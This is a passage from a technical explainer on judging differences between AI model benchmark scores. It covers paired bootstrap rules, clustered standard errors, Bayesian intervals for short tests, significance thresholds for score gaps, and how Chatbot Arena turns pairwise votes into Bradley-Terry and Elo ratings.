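#### The 95% rule and the 95% interval

In the middle case, 40 against 25, the redrawn gaps centre on 3 points with a standard deviation of 1.6. A is ahead in about 96.5% of redraws, B in 2.6%, and the rest are ties. Splitting the ties evenly gives A a resample share of 97%.

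Translation researchers traditionally call a system better if it wins at least 95% of the redraws. By that rule, A is better. The percentile interval uses the same redraws and is the range of gaps left after removing the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. Here it runs from about −0.2 to 6.2 points, which includes zero, so by this rule the test has not shown that A is better.

The rules give different results because the 95% rule is one-sided, with a 5% risk of error in the direction of the lead, while the interval is two-sided, with only a 2.5% risk in each direction. Matching a two-sided test at the 5% level requires the leading model to be ahead in about 97.5% of resamples.

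A one-sided rule is legitimate if the analyst chose the direction before seeing the results. For example, a team might decide in advance to replace its current model only if the new one is better, treating "equal" and "worse" alike. If the analyst tests whichever model is ahead, the test will wrongly declare a winner between two equal models about 10% of the time, because either one can be ahead by chance.

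*Contrastive Decoding* uses both rules. It calls a difference significant if the 95% percentile interval excludes zero, but it bases the stars in its head-to-head table on one-sided p-values. The result on EWoK, a test of world knowledge, has one star, for a p-value between 0.01 and 0.05, so readers can't tell whether the two-sided interval excludes zero.

#### Centred tests

A percentile interval uses redrawn gaps, which scatter around the observed gap. A p-value depends on how the gap would scatter if the models were equal. To estimate this, a centred test subtracts the observed gap from every redrawn gap, so that the results scatter around zero. The two-sided p-value is the share of these centred gaps that are at least as far from zero, in either direction, as the observed gap. In the middle case it is about 0.07.

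Yu and colleagues use a centred two-sided test for their significance marks and percentile intervals for their charts. To calculate the p-value, they add one to both the count of extreme redraws and the total number of redraws. With 1,000 redraws, the smallest possible p-value is then about 0.001 instead of zero, which is sensible because 1,000 redraws can't establish that an extreme result is impossible.

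The two methods agree closely if the redrawn gaps are symmetric. With 20 against 5, the gaps are slightly skewed, so doubling the share of redraws in which A is not ahead gives a p-value of about 0.002, while the centred test gives about 0.004. That difference shouldn't change anyone's decision, but the skew can be much larger on short tests.

Approximate randomization directly simulates the case where the two models are equally good. It gives each question a 50% chance of having the two models' answers swapped, then recalculates the gap. When answers are marked right or wrong, a swap affects the gap only if one model is right and the other is wrong, so the method reproduces McNemar's exact test. *Statistical significance testing* (2020), a blog post on translation research, reports that the bootstrap and approximate randomization tend to reach the same conclusions. SacreBLEU, a widely used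 program for calculating BLEU, has offered both methods since version 2.0. The post advises readers not to rely too heavily on significance tests of automatic translation scores, and to prefer human evaluation where possible.

The number of redraws matters most in borderline cases. In the middle case, about one in twenty sets of 1,000 redraws would give a percentile interval that excludes zero, purely by chance in the redrawing. With 10,000 redraws, this would almost never happen. Redraws take little compute compared with running the models, so there is little reason to stop at 1,000.

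#### When the resample share is the probability of being ahead

Under some conditions, the resample share is close to the probability that A is better, meaning that A's true score is higher. We can calculate that probability directly if we assume that, before the test, every way of dividing questions among the four outcomes (both right, only A right, only B right, both wrong) was equally plausible. It then equals the probability that a random draw from a Beta(w + 1, l + 1) distribution exceeds one half, where w is the number of questions only A got right and l is the number only B got right.

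| Only A right / only B right | Resample share, ties split | Probability of being ahead, flat prior | Two-sided p-value (McNemar) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 / 5 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.003 |
| 40 / 25 | 97% | 97% | 0.063 |
| 100 / 85 | 86% | 86% | 0.27 |

So in the middle case A is probably better, even though the result is not significant at the usual level. A team that has to choose a model today should choose A if the two cost the same, but a researcher who wants to announce that A's method works has good reason to collect more data first.

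The share and the probability agree because the prior is flat. A sceptical prior, centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1 point, lowers the probability for the middle case to about 84%. The share is also unreliable if only a handful of questions are discordant, or if the analyst redraws related questions as though they were independent.

### What the analyst redraws decides what the result is about

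Resampling the questions simulates a new test with different questions of the same kind. An analyst can also resample whole tasks, passages or training runs, and each choice supports a different claim.

Wang and colleagues redrew both questions and tasks. TGTree averaged 55.88% over 11 tasks and Pause-2 averaged 55.80%. To see how much this ranking depended on the choice of tasks, they redrew the 11 tasks with replacement 10,000 times. TGTree ranked first in 52% of the redraws, Pause-2 in 42%, and a third model in the remaining 6%. When they removed one task, BoolQ, and repeated the process, TGTree ranked first in 27% of the redraws and Pause-2 in 67%.

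TGTree leads Pause-2 by 4.2 points on BoolQ, with a paired interval from 2.0 to 6.3, so this lead is well established. But which model is better "on average" depends on whether BoolQ belongs in the average. The 52% also refers to finishing first among five models, which is harder than beating one rival.

The unit also affects the width of the interval. If the 11 tasks stay the same and only the questions change, the study's task-by-task results imply a margin of error of about 0.8 points for the average gap of 0.08 points. If the tasks could change too, the margin grows to about 1.2 points. Even that is probably too small, because the 11 tasks are not a random sample from a larger collection, and two of them overlap, since MMLU-Redux consists of re-checked MMLU questions.

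Training runs raise the same issue. *Contrastive Decoding* uses ten runs of each training recipe, with different random seeds, but its bootstrap averages over the runs and redraws only the test questions. Its intervals therefore describe how these particular trained models would do on new questions. To support a claim about the recipes, the bootstrap would have to redraw the runs too.

### Related questions need clustered errors

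All the tests so far treat each question as a separate piece of evidence, so a single misread passage can count several times.

Suppose the 500 questions come from 100 passages with five questions each, and only A is right on 20 questions while only B is right on 5. In an extreme case, the 20 questions make up four whole passages and the 5 make up another. Then A has beaten B on four passages and lost on one, which is weak evidence that A is better. The ordinary paired z-score is still 3.0, and McNemar's test and a bootstrap over questions are just as misleading.

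Miller's clustered standard error for a paired gap corrects this. For each question, take the difference d minus the average difference. Add these deviations within each passage (or other cluster), square each passage's total, and add up the squares:

clustered paired standard error = (1/n) × √( Σ over clusters of ( Σ over questions in the cluster of (d − average d) )² )

If the questions in a passage are unrelated, their deviations partly cancel, and the result is close to the ordinary standard error. Deviations that move together add up to large totals, which increase the standard error. In the extreme case, it rises from 1.0 to 2.2 points, and z falls from 3.0 to 1.4.

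The effect on real tests varies widely. For Anthropic models, Miller reports these standard errors of single scores:

| Test | What related questions share | Ordinary | Clustered | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | A passage | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | A maths problem, in ten languages | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | A passage | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

A comparison needs the clustered standard error of the difference, which these figures don't give. Pairing removes the difficulty that a passage poses equally for both models, but not the effect of a passage that suits one model better. In Miller's invented example of two models on MGSM, accounting for clustering changes whether the lead is significant at the 5% level. One model leads by 2.7 points, and the clustered paired standard error is 1.7, so z is 1.6. Treating the 2,500 questions as independent, with the same correlation between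 the models' scores, would have given a standard error of about 0.95 and a z-score of 2.8.

A bootstrap can account for related questions if it resamples whole clusters of them. Yu and colleagues resample passages for a reading test, and for a test of word meanings they resample groups of questions connected by a shared word or source sentence.

Both remedies need a reasonable number of clusters, however many questions there are. Qiu measured how often nominal 95% intervals for a single model's score contained the true value. The ordinary interval did so 99% of the time with 100 maths problems from 100 different templates, but only 51% of the time with 100 problems from 10 templates, although it was about as wide in both cases. Redrawing whole templates raised the 51% only to 85%. On SWE-bench Verified, intervals made by redrawing repositories contained the true value 53% of the time with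 40 tasks from two repositories. With 40 tasks from one repository they never did, because every redraw is the same and the interval has no width.

The missing information has to come from outside the test. Qiu used pilot data to estimate how similar problems from the same source are, then multiplied the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect from the planning formula. For the 10 templates, this factor was 2.77, which raised the standard error from 3.4 points to 9.4, close to the true spread of 9.2. Coverage on the concentrated tests rose to between 93% and 98%. However, when a problem counted as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded, the widened interval contained the true score only 76% of the time with 10 templates.

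### Short tests and few disagreements

Most of these methods also rely on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results follows a roughly normal distribution. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) examined what happens with few results. They drew 100 true accuracies at random and simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, with 200 tests of each length per accuracy, or 80,000 in all. They then counted how often each kind of interval contained the true value.

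The normal 95% interval for a single score contained the true accuracy less than 95% of the time at every test length, and much of the shortfall comes from very high and very low scores. On 100 questions, the interval contains the true accuracy 94.3% of the time for a model whose true accuracy is 50%, but only about 87% of the time for one whose true accuracy is 98%. This is mainly because the 98% model gets every question right in 13% of tests, and the interval then shrinks to a single point at 100%. Models near the top of an almost solved benchmark have this problem.

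The bootstrap did not fix the problem, because it only resamples the observed results. If a model has no wrong answers, no resample will contain any. For two models on the same questions, Bowyer and colleagues found that every non-Bayesian method they tried fell well short of the right coverage on small tests. When the questions were clustered, Miller's correction did not restore the right coverage on short tests, and only a Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right coverage at every test length.

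Their recommendations depend on what the analyst has:

| Situation | Recommended on a short test |
|---|---|
| One score, answers right or wrong | Wilson interval, or a Bayesian interval with a flat prior |
| Two models, only their totals known | Bayesian interval for the difference |
| Two models, same questions | Bayesian interval that models the correlation |
| Questions in related groups | Bayesian model with a separate accuracy for each group |
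| A score that is not a simple average, such as F1 | Bayesian interval built from the underlying counts |

(F1 combines the share of a model's positive answers that are correct with the share of true positives that it finds.)

To compare two models on the same questions, a computer draws 10,000 combinations of A's accuracy, B's accuracy and the correlation between them from the prior. It weights each combination by how well it predicts the observed counts of both right, only A right, only B right and both wrong, then redraws combinations in proportion to their weights. The middle 95% of the accuracy differences in the redrawn combinations form the interval, and the share of those combinations in which A's accuracy is higher is the probability that A is ahead. A simpler option is to use separate flat priors for the two models, which Bowyer and colleagues consider a reasonable substitute, though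 it usually gives wider intervals.

The main experiments gave the Bayesian methods some advantage because the true accuracies came from the same flat distribution that these methods used as their prior. A Bayesian interval always has the right coverage on average when its prior matches the source of the data. Bowyer and colleagues therefore repeated the experiments with true accuracies that were mostly high or mostly low. The Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the normal ones, and often did better.

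They agree that the normal approximation is good enough when its assumptions hold, but see no reason to depend on it, since nobody can say in advance how many questions are enough and the alternatives are just as easy to run and no worse on long tests. Miller's formulas are meant for tests with a large number of questions, and Wang accepts the approximation above about 100. There is little practical disagreement about a single mid-range score. At 100 questions, the approximation reduces coverage by a percentage point or two, far less than Qiu lost by ignoring shared templates.

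For a paired comparison, though, the accuracy of the approximation depends on the number of discordant questions, so the total number of questions is a poor guide. If A gets five questions right that B misses on a 30-question test, and B gets none right that A misses, the paired formula gives a z-score of 2.4 and a p-value of 0.014. In the bootstrap, A is ahead in 99.6% of redraws, and the percentile interval runs from 3 to 30 points. Yet the evidence is equivalent to five coin tosses that all came up heads. Five tosses of a fair coin come up all heads or all tails one time in 16, so McNemar's exact test gives a p-value of 0.0625. On a 500-question test with the same five discordant questions, the paired formula gives a p-value of 0.025, while the exact test still gives 0.0625.

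## Can the size of a gap stand in for a test?

A published table usually gives each model's score but no question-by-question results. Without those, readers can't run a paired test, so they judge a lead by its size. Researchers often do the same with their own results. Slator, a news site for the language industry, reported on a survey of machine-translation papers. The yearly share of papers that ran significance tests peaked at 65% and fell sharply after 2016. Most papers called a result "significant" simply because the score difference was large.

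The size of a gap can replace a significance test if the standard error is known in advance. If every pair of models on a benchmark had the same standard error, a single cutoff in points would separate the significant gaps from the rest.

### Thresholds for a fixed test set

Berg-Kirkpatrick, Burkett and Klein (2012), in *An Empirical Investigation of Statistical Significance in NLP*, looked for such numbers in several language-processing tasks. To get enough pairs of systems, they retrained existing ones on training sets redrawn with replacement from the original. For each pair they calculated the gain on the task's usual measure and a p-value from the paired bootstrap, which showed how large a gain had to be before the p-value fell below 0.05. Data from public competitions showed the same trends. Reading-group notes from ÚFAL (2013), a computational linguistics institute in Prague, list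 the thresholds:

| Task and measure | Test set | Related systems | Unrelated systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, BLEU | 2,034 sentences | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Sentence structure, F1 | One section of a newspaper corpus | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| Word dependencies, accuracy | 690 sentences | 1.20 | 1.51 |
| Word alignment, error rate | 100 sentences | 0.50 | 1.12 |

Translation researchers already had a rule of thumb that gains become statistically significant at about 0.5 BLEU, and the study found such rules fairly accurate when the test set's size and domain are fixed. Related systems reach significance with smaller gains because they tend to do well and badly on the same sentences. Unrelated translation systems needed a gain about a third larger than related ones, and unrelated word aligners needed one more than twice as large.

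The thresholds also depend on the length of the test. If they shrink with the square root of the number of sentences, as standard errors do, the 0.28 BLEU threshold for related systems becomes about 0.56 on a test of 500 sentences. A significant result on one kind of text also may not hold on another. When parsers were compared on newspaper articles, the p-value had to be below 0.00125 for the result to reasonably predict which parser would do better on the Brown corpus, which contains mixed genres.

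### A shortcut for tests marked right or wrong

Wang found a similar regularity among current language models. If two models have scores close to s and answer each of n questions once, then for most pairs

standard error of the gap ≈ √( s(1 − s) / n )

This is the same formula as for the standard error of a single score. So if a table prints a 95% margin of error beside each score, a gap is significant roughly when it is larger than one of those margins. For two models scoring about 80% on 500 questions, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or 1.8 points, so a gap must be at least 1.96 times that, or 3.5 points, to be significant. Treating the scores as independent would raise the requirement to 5.0 points.

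The shortcut gives these gaps for p < 0.05:

| Questions | Scores near 50% | Near 80% or 20% | Near 90% or 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 6.9 points | 5.5 | 4.2 |
| 500 | 4.4 | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| 10,000 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The formula amounts to assuming a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' question-by-question scores, which halves the variance of the gap. In the 500-question example, this correlation means about 80 discordant questions.

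Wang explains why so many pairs come out near this value. Suppose models of similar ability have the same chance u of getting a given question right, and answer independently. The variance of the difference is then 2u(1 − u), averaged over the questions. If u follows a Beta(s, 1 − s) distribution, that average is exactly s(1 − s). This distribution is concentrated near 0 and 1, so models that score 50% would solve about 41% of questions either less than 10% or more than 90% of the time. Real question-level results fit the distribution well, and the measured noise on SWE-bench Verified and MATH500 matches what it predicts. Wang suspects that language models are this alike because developers train them on similar data with similar methods. If u were instead spread evenly from 0 to 1, the true variance would be a third larger than the shortcut predicts.

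Models that are close to guessing don't fit the pattern, because their results are nearly uncorrelated. For two guessers on a four-option test with 500 questions, the shortcut gives a threshold of 3.8 points, but the correct threshold is 5.4. The shortcut may also understate the noise of distilled models, which learn from another model's outputs, because they have fewer questions where their chance of a correct answer is near 0 or 1 than other models with the same score.

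When two models are closely related, using the shortcut can lead to the opposite error, where a statistically significant gap is dismissed as too small. The shortcut still works if both models choose their answers with a good deal of randomness, because even two runs of one model then disagree on many questions. It fails when their answers barely vary from run to run. Suppose a developer changes one setting of a model that scores about 80% on 500 questions, and only 20 results change, 16 for the better and 4 for the worse. The gain is 2.4 points, well below the required 3.5, but McNemar's exact test gives a p-value of 0.012. The 3.5-point requirement is also too strict when each score is an average over many answers. If it shrank by as much as Wang estimated for 36 answers per task on SWE-bench Verified, it would fall to about 0.8 points.

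In the comparison of TGTree with Pause-2, the shortcut overestimates the margin on one benchmark and underestimates it on the other. On HellaSwag, it gives 0.95 points, compared with 0.75 from the paired analysis. On BoolQ, where the models' results were much less alike, it gives 1.6, compared with 2.1. Errors of this size matter only for gaps near the threshold. A lead of twice the required size is probably real, unless the questions come in related groups, which the shortcut ignores.

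Published tables often cover several benchmarks, and Wang suggests combining them by z-score. With equal weights, the combined z-score is the sum of the separate ones divided by the square root of their number. Leads with z-scores of 1.2, 1.5 and 0.9 are each inconclusive, but together they give 3.6/√3, or about 2.1. Averaging the raw scores instead can waste information. Wang expects the average of MMLU, with over 10,000 questions, and HumanEval, with 164, to be less reliable than MMLU alone. The combined z-score is valid only if whoever made the table didn't leave out benchmarks the leader lost.

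### From a metric gap to agreement with people

Translations have no single right answer, so people may not agree that a system is better even when its lead on an automatic metric is well established. In *Navigating the Metrics Maze*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) estimated how often people agree with a metric about which of two systems is better, depending on the size of the gap. They used ToShip23, a private collection with human judgements on 6,530 pairs of translation systems in 94 languages. For each gap size, they took the 300 pairs whose gaps were closest to that size, calculated the share in which the metric and the human scores favoured the same system, and then fitted a smooth curve to these shares. The table gives the resulting thresholds for BLEU and for CometKiwi, a neural network that rates translations without needing a human reference translation.

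| Agreement with people | BLEU gap | CometKiwi gap |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 1.06 | 0.24 |
| 70% | 1.39 | 0.33 |
| 80% | 2.34 | 0.53 |
| 85% | 3.35 | 0.67 |
| 90% | never reached | 0.85 |

The BLEU column is rough. Before smoothing, agreement reached 80% only at a gap of about 3.5 points, where the smoothed curve is above 85%. This type of curve also starts at half its maximum. BLEU's maximum is below 90%, so the curve puts agreement below 45% at a gap of zero, where it should be 50%.

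The averages also hide a large difference between related and unrelated systems. A gap of 2 BLEU matched human judgement about 90% of the time when one system was an improved version of the other, but only about 55% of the time when different teams had built them. Kocmi and colleagues conclude that nobody should use BLEU to compare unrelated systems. CometKiwi did much better on these pairs. The thresholds worked reasonably well on 1,414 pairs from public translation contests, although they overestimated agreement for some metrics and underestimated it for others. Almost none of the systems in the study were large language models, so the figures may not apply to current translation systems.

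A gap can be statistically significant even when agreement is low. Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues found that 0.28 BLEU was enough for significance between related systems on 2,034 sentences. In the fitted curve, agreement at a gap of 0.27 BLEU is no better than chance, though related systems would do somewhat better than this average. When Kocmi and colleagues resampled test sets of increasing length for three pairs of systems, the average gap stayed about the same while the p-value kept falling. A longer test set reduces the effect of chance in which sentences are included, but it doesn't correct a metric that rewards the wrong things.

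A short test can produce the reverse. By the same square-root scaling, a gap of 2.34 BLEU between unrelated systems would not be significant on 50 sentences, yet the conversion would still give 80% agreement. Kocmi and colleagues consider it an advantage that their measure doesn't depend on test length. But in their experiment, individual gaps varied more on tests of under 500 sentences, and the conversion doesn't reflect this. They recommend reporting the estimated agreement with the gap and a significance test.

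### How often one training run beats another

*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) proposed comparing training methods, whose scores vary from run to run, by the probability of outperforming, the chance that one run of method A scores higher than one run of method B. To estimate it, researchers train both methods many times, varying the data split, the starting weights and as many other arbitrary choices as they can. They then pair each run of A with a run of B, preferably one that used the same data split, and calculate the share of pairs in which A scores higher. Like a win rate, this probability doesn't approach 100% as researchers add more runs.

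Their rule uses a bootstrap interval around the share. A counts as better if the lower end is above 50%, which makes the result significant, and the upper end is above 75%, which makes it "meaningful". They chose 75% because it separated noise from typical published improvements in five case studies, which ranged from image classification to predicting how peptides bind to proteins. To keep the risks of a false positive and of a missed improvement at 5% each, the number of runs per method has to be at least

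( (1.645 + 1.645) / (√6 × (0.75 − 0.5)) )² ≈ 29

Detecting a probability of 55% would take more than 700 pairs. The second condition is weaker than it sounds, because the estimate can be below 75%. If A wins 20 of 29 pairs, or 69%, the interval runs from about 52% to 86%, and A passes.

In simulations based on the case studies, comparing single runs missed about 75% of meaningful improvements and wrongly declared a winner about 10% of the time. Using the probability of outperforming missed about 30% and wrongly declared a winner 5% of the time. Comparing averages over 50 runs missed about 90%, mainly because Bouthillier and colleagues required a gain of about two standard deviations of a single run, to match published improvements. For independent, normally distributed runs, a 75% probability of outperforming corresponds to a gain of only 0.95 standard deviations. A test on the averages with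 a lower required gain would have missed far fewer improvements.

The main objection to the measure is that it hides the size of the gain. For such runs,

probability of outperforming = Φ( gain / (σ√2) )

where σ is the standard deviation between runs and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If σ is 0.1 points, a gain of 0.1 points is enough for 75%. If σ is 4.4 points, as in the Greek reasoning experiment, it takes 4.2 points. In the flight-delay experiment, the larger model's 72% share of single-run wins would not tell a buyer that its lead was only 0.9 points.

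The 75% rule applies in fewer cases than the shortcut for right-or-wrong tests. Bouthillier and colleagues say their framework does not apply to finished models that customers use through an API (a way for other software to connect to the model), because customers can't retrain them.

Reinforcement-learning researchers, who train programs by trial and error, adopted the measure but dropped the pass mark. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues recommend averaging it over tasks and reporting it with an interval, alongside measures of the improvement's size. They advise against yes-or-no significance tests. Papers in their field typically use 3 to 10 runs. Five runs on more than 50 Atari games can take over 1,000 days of GPU time, so 29 runs per method are often impractical.

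Later papers changed the details. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (2022) used the measure on 61 Atari games to test whether a method is generally better, not by how much. Its main version of the measure counts ties as wins, so two methods that always tie would each get 100%. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) normally counts a tie as half a win. It also adds a "probability of dominance", the chance that one method beats all the others. With three equally good methods, this is about 33% each, so a low figure may only mean that there were many competitors.

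Many papers still report only three training runs per method. *When +1% Is Not Enough* (2025) examined gains of mostly 0.5 to 2 points over three runs. Unpaired tests sometimes gave p-values below 0.01, while a paired test based on random swaps gave about 0.24. Three pairs allow only eight combinations of swaps, so the paired test's two-sided p-value can't fall meaningfully below 0.25, however large the gain is. The paper nevertheless presents the 0.24 as healthy caution.

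Some recent work applies the same idea to redrawn test data instead of new training runs. *Bag of Tricks or Bag of Myths?* (2026), on assessing suicide risk, reports a change that raised the score by 0.0084 and came out ahead in 89% of redraws. It calls this "a small effect established consistently". The paper also calculates how much picking the best of eight equally good changes inflates a gain. Its formula gives an upper bound of 0.014; the expected value for normally distributed noise is about 0.010. Both exceed the 0.0084 gain, so a reader needs to know how many changes the researchers tried before judging a lead by its size.

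Newer guidance again considers the size of the gain alongside the probability. *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (2026) divides the average gap by the standard deviation of the gaps across tasks and sets a minimum of 0.2. The paper describes a gap of this size as slightly exceeding the variation between tasks, but the gap is only a fifth of that variation. If the gaps are normally distributed, the leader would win on about 58% of tasks at this minimum. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) includes a rescaled probability of outperforming, the chance of winning minus the chance of losing, among its measures of effect size. For a headline result, it recommends first giving the gain and its interval in natural units, such as "mean latency reduced by 70 ms", and using the p-value only as support.

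## From votes to ratings: what a gap in Elo points means

A vote between two answers doesn't give either model a score of its own, so a leaderboard built from votes has to calculate one. The best-known example is Chatbot Arena, which university researchers working under the name LMSYS launched in 2023. A company called Arena, formerly LMArena, now runs it. A visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them, for "tie" or for "both are bad". The site reveals the names only after the vote. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) reported in *Chatbot Arena* that the site had collected about 240,000 votes on more than 50 models by January 2024. Arena (2026) counted 9.2 million votes on 427 models by 22 November 2026.

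The obvious score is the percentage of votes a model wins, but that depends on its opponents. Chiang and colleagues deliberately showed closely matched pairs more often, because those are the hardest to separate. Under the sampling policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), public models usually have equal chances of appearing, but new and leading models can appear more often. Three invented models show the problem:

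| Pair | Votes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 50 | A wins 30, B wins 20 |
| B against C | 100 | B wins 80, C wins 20 |
| A against C | 10 | A wins 7, C wins 3 |

B has won 100 of its 150 votes (67%) and A has won 37 of its 60 (62%), although A won most of the votes between the two. B's percentage is higher because two thirds of its votes were against C, the weakest model, compared with one sixth of A's.

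### The Bradley-Terry model

The Bradley-Terry model corrects for this by giving each model a single strength x and deriving every win rate from differences in strength:

P(i beats j) = 1 / ( 1 + e^−(x_i − x_j) ) = π_i / (π_i + π_j), where π = e^x

In the second form, a model with π = 4 beats a model with π = 1 on four prompts out of five. The likelihood is the probability of all the observed votes for a given set of strengths. If w_ij is the number of times i beat j, it is

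L = product over all pairs of P(i beats j)^w_ij × P(j beats i)^w_ji

The fit chooses the strengths that maximize L, the likelihood of the observed votes. Setting the derivative of log L to zero shows that each model's expected number of wins, against the opponents it actually met, must equal the number it won.

One can reach that point by hand, starting with every π at 1 and repeatedly replacing each one with

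new π_i = (wins of i) / ( sum over opponents j of n_ij / (π_i + π_j) )

where n_ij is the number of votes between i and j. On the first pass, A gets 37 / (50/2 + 10/2) = 1.23, B gets 1.33 and C gets 0.42. Only the ratios matter, so the table divides each by C's value:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one pass | 2.95 | 3.19 | 1 |
| After two passes | 3.98 | 3.59 | 1 |
| Final | 4.96 | 3.69 | 1 |

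The first pass treats all opponents as equal, so it ranks the models by raw percentage, with B first. The second pass accounts for C being weak, and A moves ahead. In the final fit, A beats B on 57.4% of prompts, B beats C on 78.7% and A beats C on 83.2%. A won 60% of its direct votes against B, but its fitted rate is lower because ratings also use indirect evidence, and A did worse than B against C.

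In practice, software fits this statistical model as a logistic regression, as *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang) describes. Each vote is a row with one column per AI model. The row has +1 for the model shown on the left, −1 for the model on the right and 0 for all others, and the outcome is 1 if the left model won. The regression coefficients are the models' strengths. Extra columns can account for other influences on the vote, such as a difference in answer length. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), since May the fit has also corrected for a bias towards the left-hand model in votes collected during ordinary chats.

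The fit works only if a chain of votes connects every model to every other. It also can't give a finite strength to a model that has never lost, because raising that model's strength always makes the votes more probable. Arena describes a version that penalizes large strengths, which keeps the estimates finite.

### The Elo scale and its arbitrary zero

Leaderboards stretch the strengths onto the Elo scale, named after Arpad Elo:

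rating = (400 / ln 10) × x + constant ≈ 173.7x + constant

expected win rate = 1 / ( 1 + 10^(−gap/400) )

In the example, A is 51 points ahead of B and 278 ahead of C. (Arena's explanation of its scores describes the conversion as multiplying by 400 and adding 1,000. With the natural-log strengths in its formulas, that would make a 400-point gap mean a 73% win rate instead of 91%.)

The constant is arbitrary, because adding 100 points to every model's rating doesn't change any win rate. A, B and C could have 1278, 1227 and 1000 points, or 278, 227 and 0. A rating therefore has no meaning on its own, and two ratings are comparable only if they come from the same fit. A sample analysis in *Arena-Rank*, the software behind LMArena's leaderboard, puts Gemini 2.5 Pro first with 1124 points, which would be close to the bottom of the live leaderboard. GPT-4 Turbo led Chatbot Arena in December 2023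 with 1217 points. In an autumn 2026 copy of Arena's table, the three OpenAI models with GPT-4 Turbo's price and context length have between 1313 and 1325 points, but more than 250 models rank above them.

Gaps do have a fixed meaning:

| Gap in Elo points | Expected win rate of the leader | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50.7% | 1.03 to 1 |
| 10 | 51.4% | 1.06 to 1 |
| 20 | 52.9% | 1.12 to 1 |
| 50 | 57.1% | 1.33 to 1 |
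| 100 | 64.0% | 1.78 to 1 |
| 400 | 90.9% | 10 to 1 |

For gaps up to about 50 points, every seven Elo points add roughly one percentage point to the higher-rated model's expected win rate. A win rate p corresponds to a gap of 400 × log₁₀( p / (1 − p) ). On 22 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led Arena's text leaderboard with 1527 points, 7 ahead of Gemini 4 Argon and 26 ahead of the model in tenth place. The leader would thus be expected to win 51.0% of votes against second place and 53.7% against tenth.

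The table converts the size of a gap but doesn't show how confident we can be in it, which depends on the rating intervals. For instance, A's 51-point lead over B comes mainly from a 30–20 vote split, and two equally good models would split 50 votes at least that unevenly about one time in five.

### Why the order of votes used to matter

Chess federations calculate ratings sequentially. After each game, a player's rating changes by

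new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

where the result is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and ½ for a draw, and K sets the size of the steps. Chatbot Arena used this method at first.

A sequential rating depends on the order of the games. Suppose two models start level, K is 32, A wins the first ten votes and B wins the next ten. After ten votes A is 221 points ahead. B's wins then move the ratings more because A is the favorite, and after twenty votes B is 130 points ahead. If B had won the first ten and A the next ten, A would finish 130 points ahead. The Bradley-Terry fit uses all twenty votes at once and gives a gap of zero in either case. Lowering K to 4 would shrink the final sequential gap to about 4 points, but a new model would then need hundreds of votes to reach its proper rating.

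In December 2023, the LMSYS blog post *Chatbot Arena* announced the change to a batch Bradley-Terry fit. LMSYS had struggled to find a K that kept ratings stable while letting new models rise quickly. It had steadied the ratings by calculating them for 1,000 random orders of the votes, but this made the confidence intervals too wide. The post also argued that the reasons for sequential updates in chess don't apply to language models. Chess players improve and decline, so recent games should count for more, but a fixed version of a model stays the same. A leaderboard also has the complete record of votes, so it doesn't need a method that works one game at a time. The two methods gave very similar average ratings and almost the same order, so the main gain was more stable ratings and more accurate intervals.

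The new method relies more heavily on each entry being one unchanging model, so LMSYS split GPT-4 into its March and June 2023 versions, whose votes it had previously pooled. A developer who silently updates a model behind the same name still violates this assumption. A sequential rating would eventually reflect such a change, while a batch fit averages the votes from before and after it. Arena has kept a sequential version for some projects, including one that rates human players alongside the models they attack.

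The step size also affects how well sequential ratings predict votes. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) predicted 24,000 votes on search assistants in order, each from the ratings at that moment. Elo predicted 43.9% of results correctly and a sequential version of Bradley-Terry predicted 46.3%. The two updates have the same form and differ mainly in how far each vote moves the ratings, so the step size is the most likely explanation for the difference in accuracy.

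### What to do with ties

Ties are common. In *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,374,996 Chatbot Arena votes up to September 2024, of which 20.4% were ties. The Bradley-Terry formula doesn't account for ties, because it assumes that one model wins. LMSYS counted a tie as half a win and half a loss. An analyst can also leave ties out, or use a statistical model that gives them their own probability.

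Two such models date from the 1960s and 1970. In the Rao-Kupper model, a voter sees a difference only when it exceeds some threshold, so with ν ≥ 1

P(i beats j) = π_i / (π_i + νπ_j)

and the probability left over after both models' wins belongs to ties. In the Davidson model, ties compete with wins as a third outcome:

P(i beats j) = π_i / ( π_i + π_j + ν√(π_iπ_j) )

P(tie) = ν√(π_iπ_j) / ( π_i + π_j + ν√(π_iπ_j) )

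Suppose that in 100 votes A wins 45, B wins 30 and 25 are ties. The size of A's lead depends on the treatment:

| Treatment of ties | A's lead in Elo points |
|---|---|
| Half a win each | 53 |
| Rao-Kupper | 56 |
| Left out | 70 |
| Davidson | 70 |

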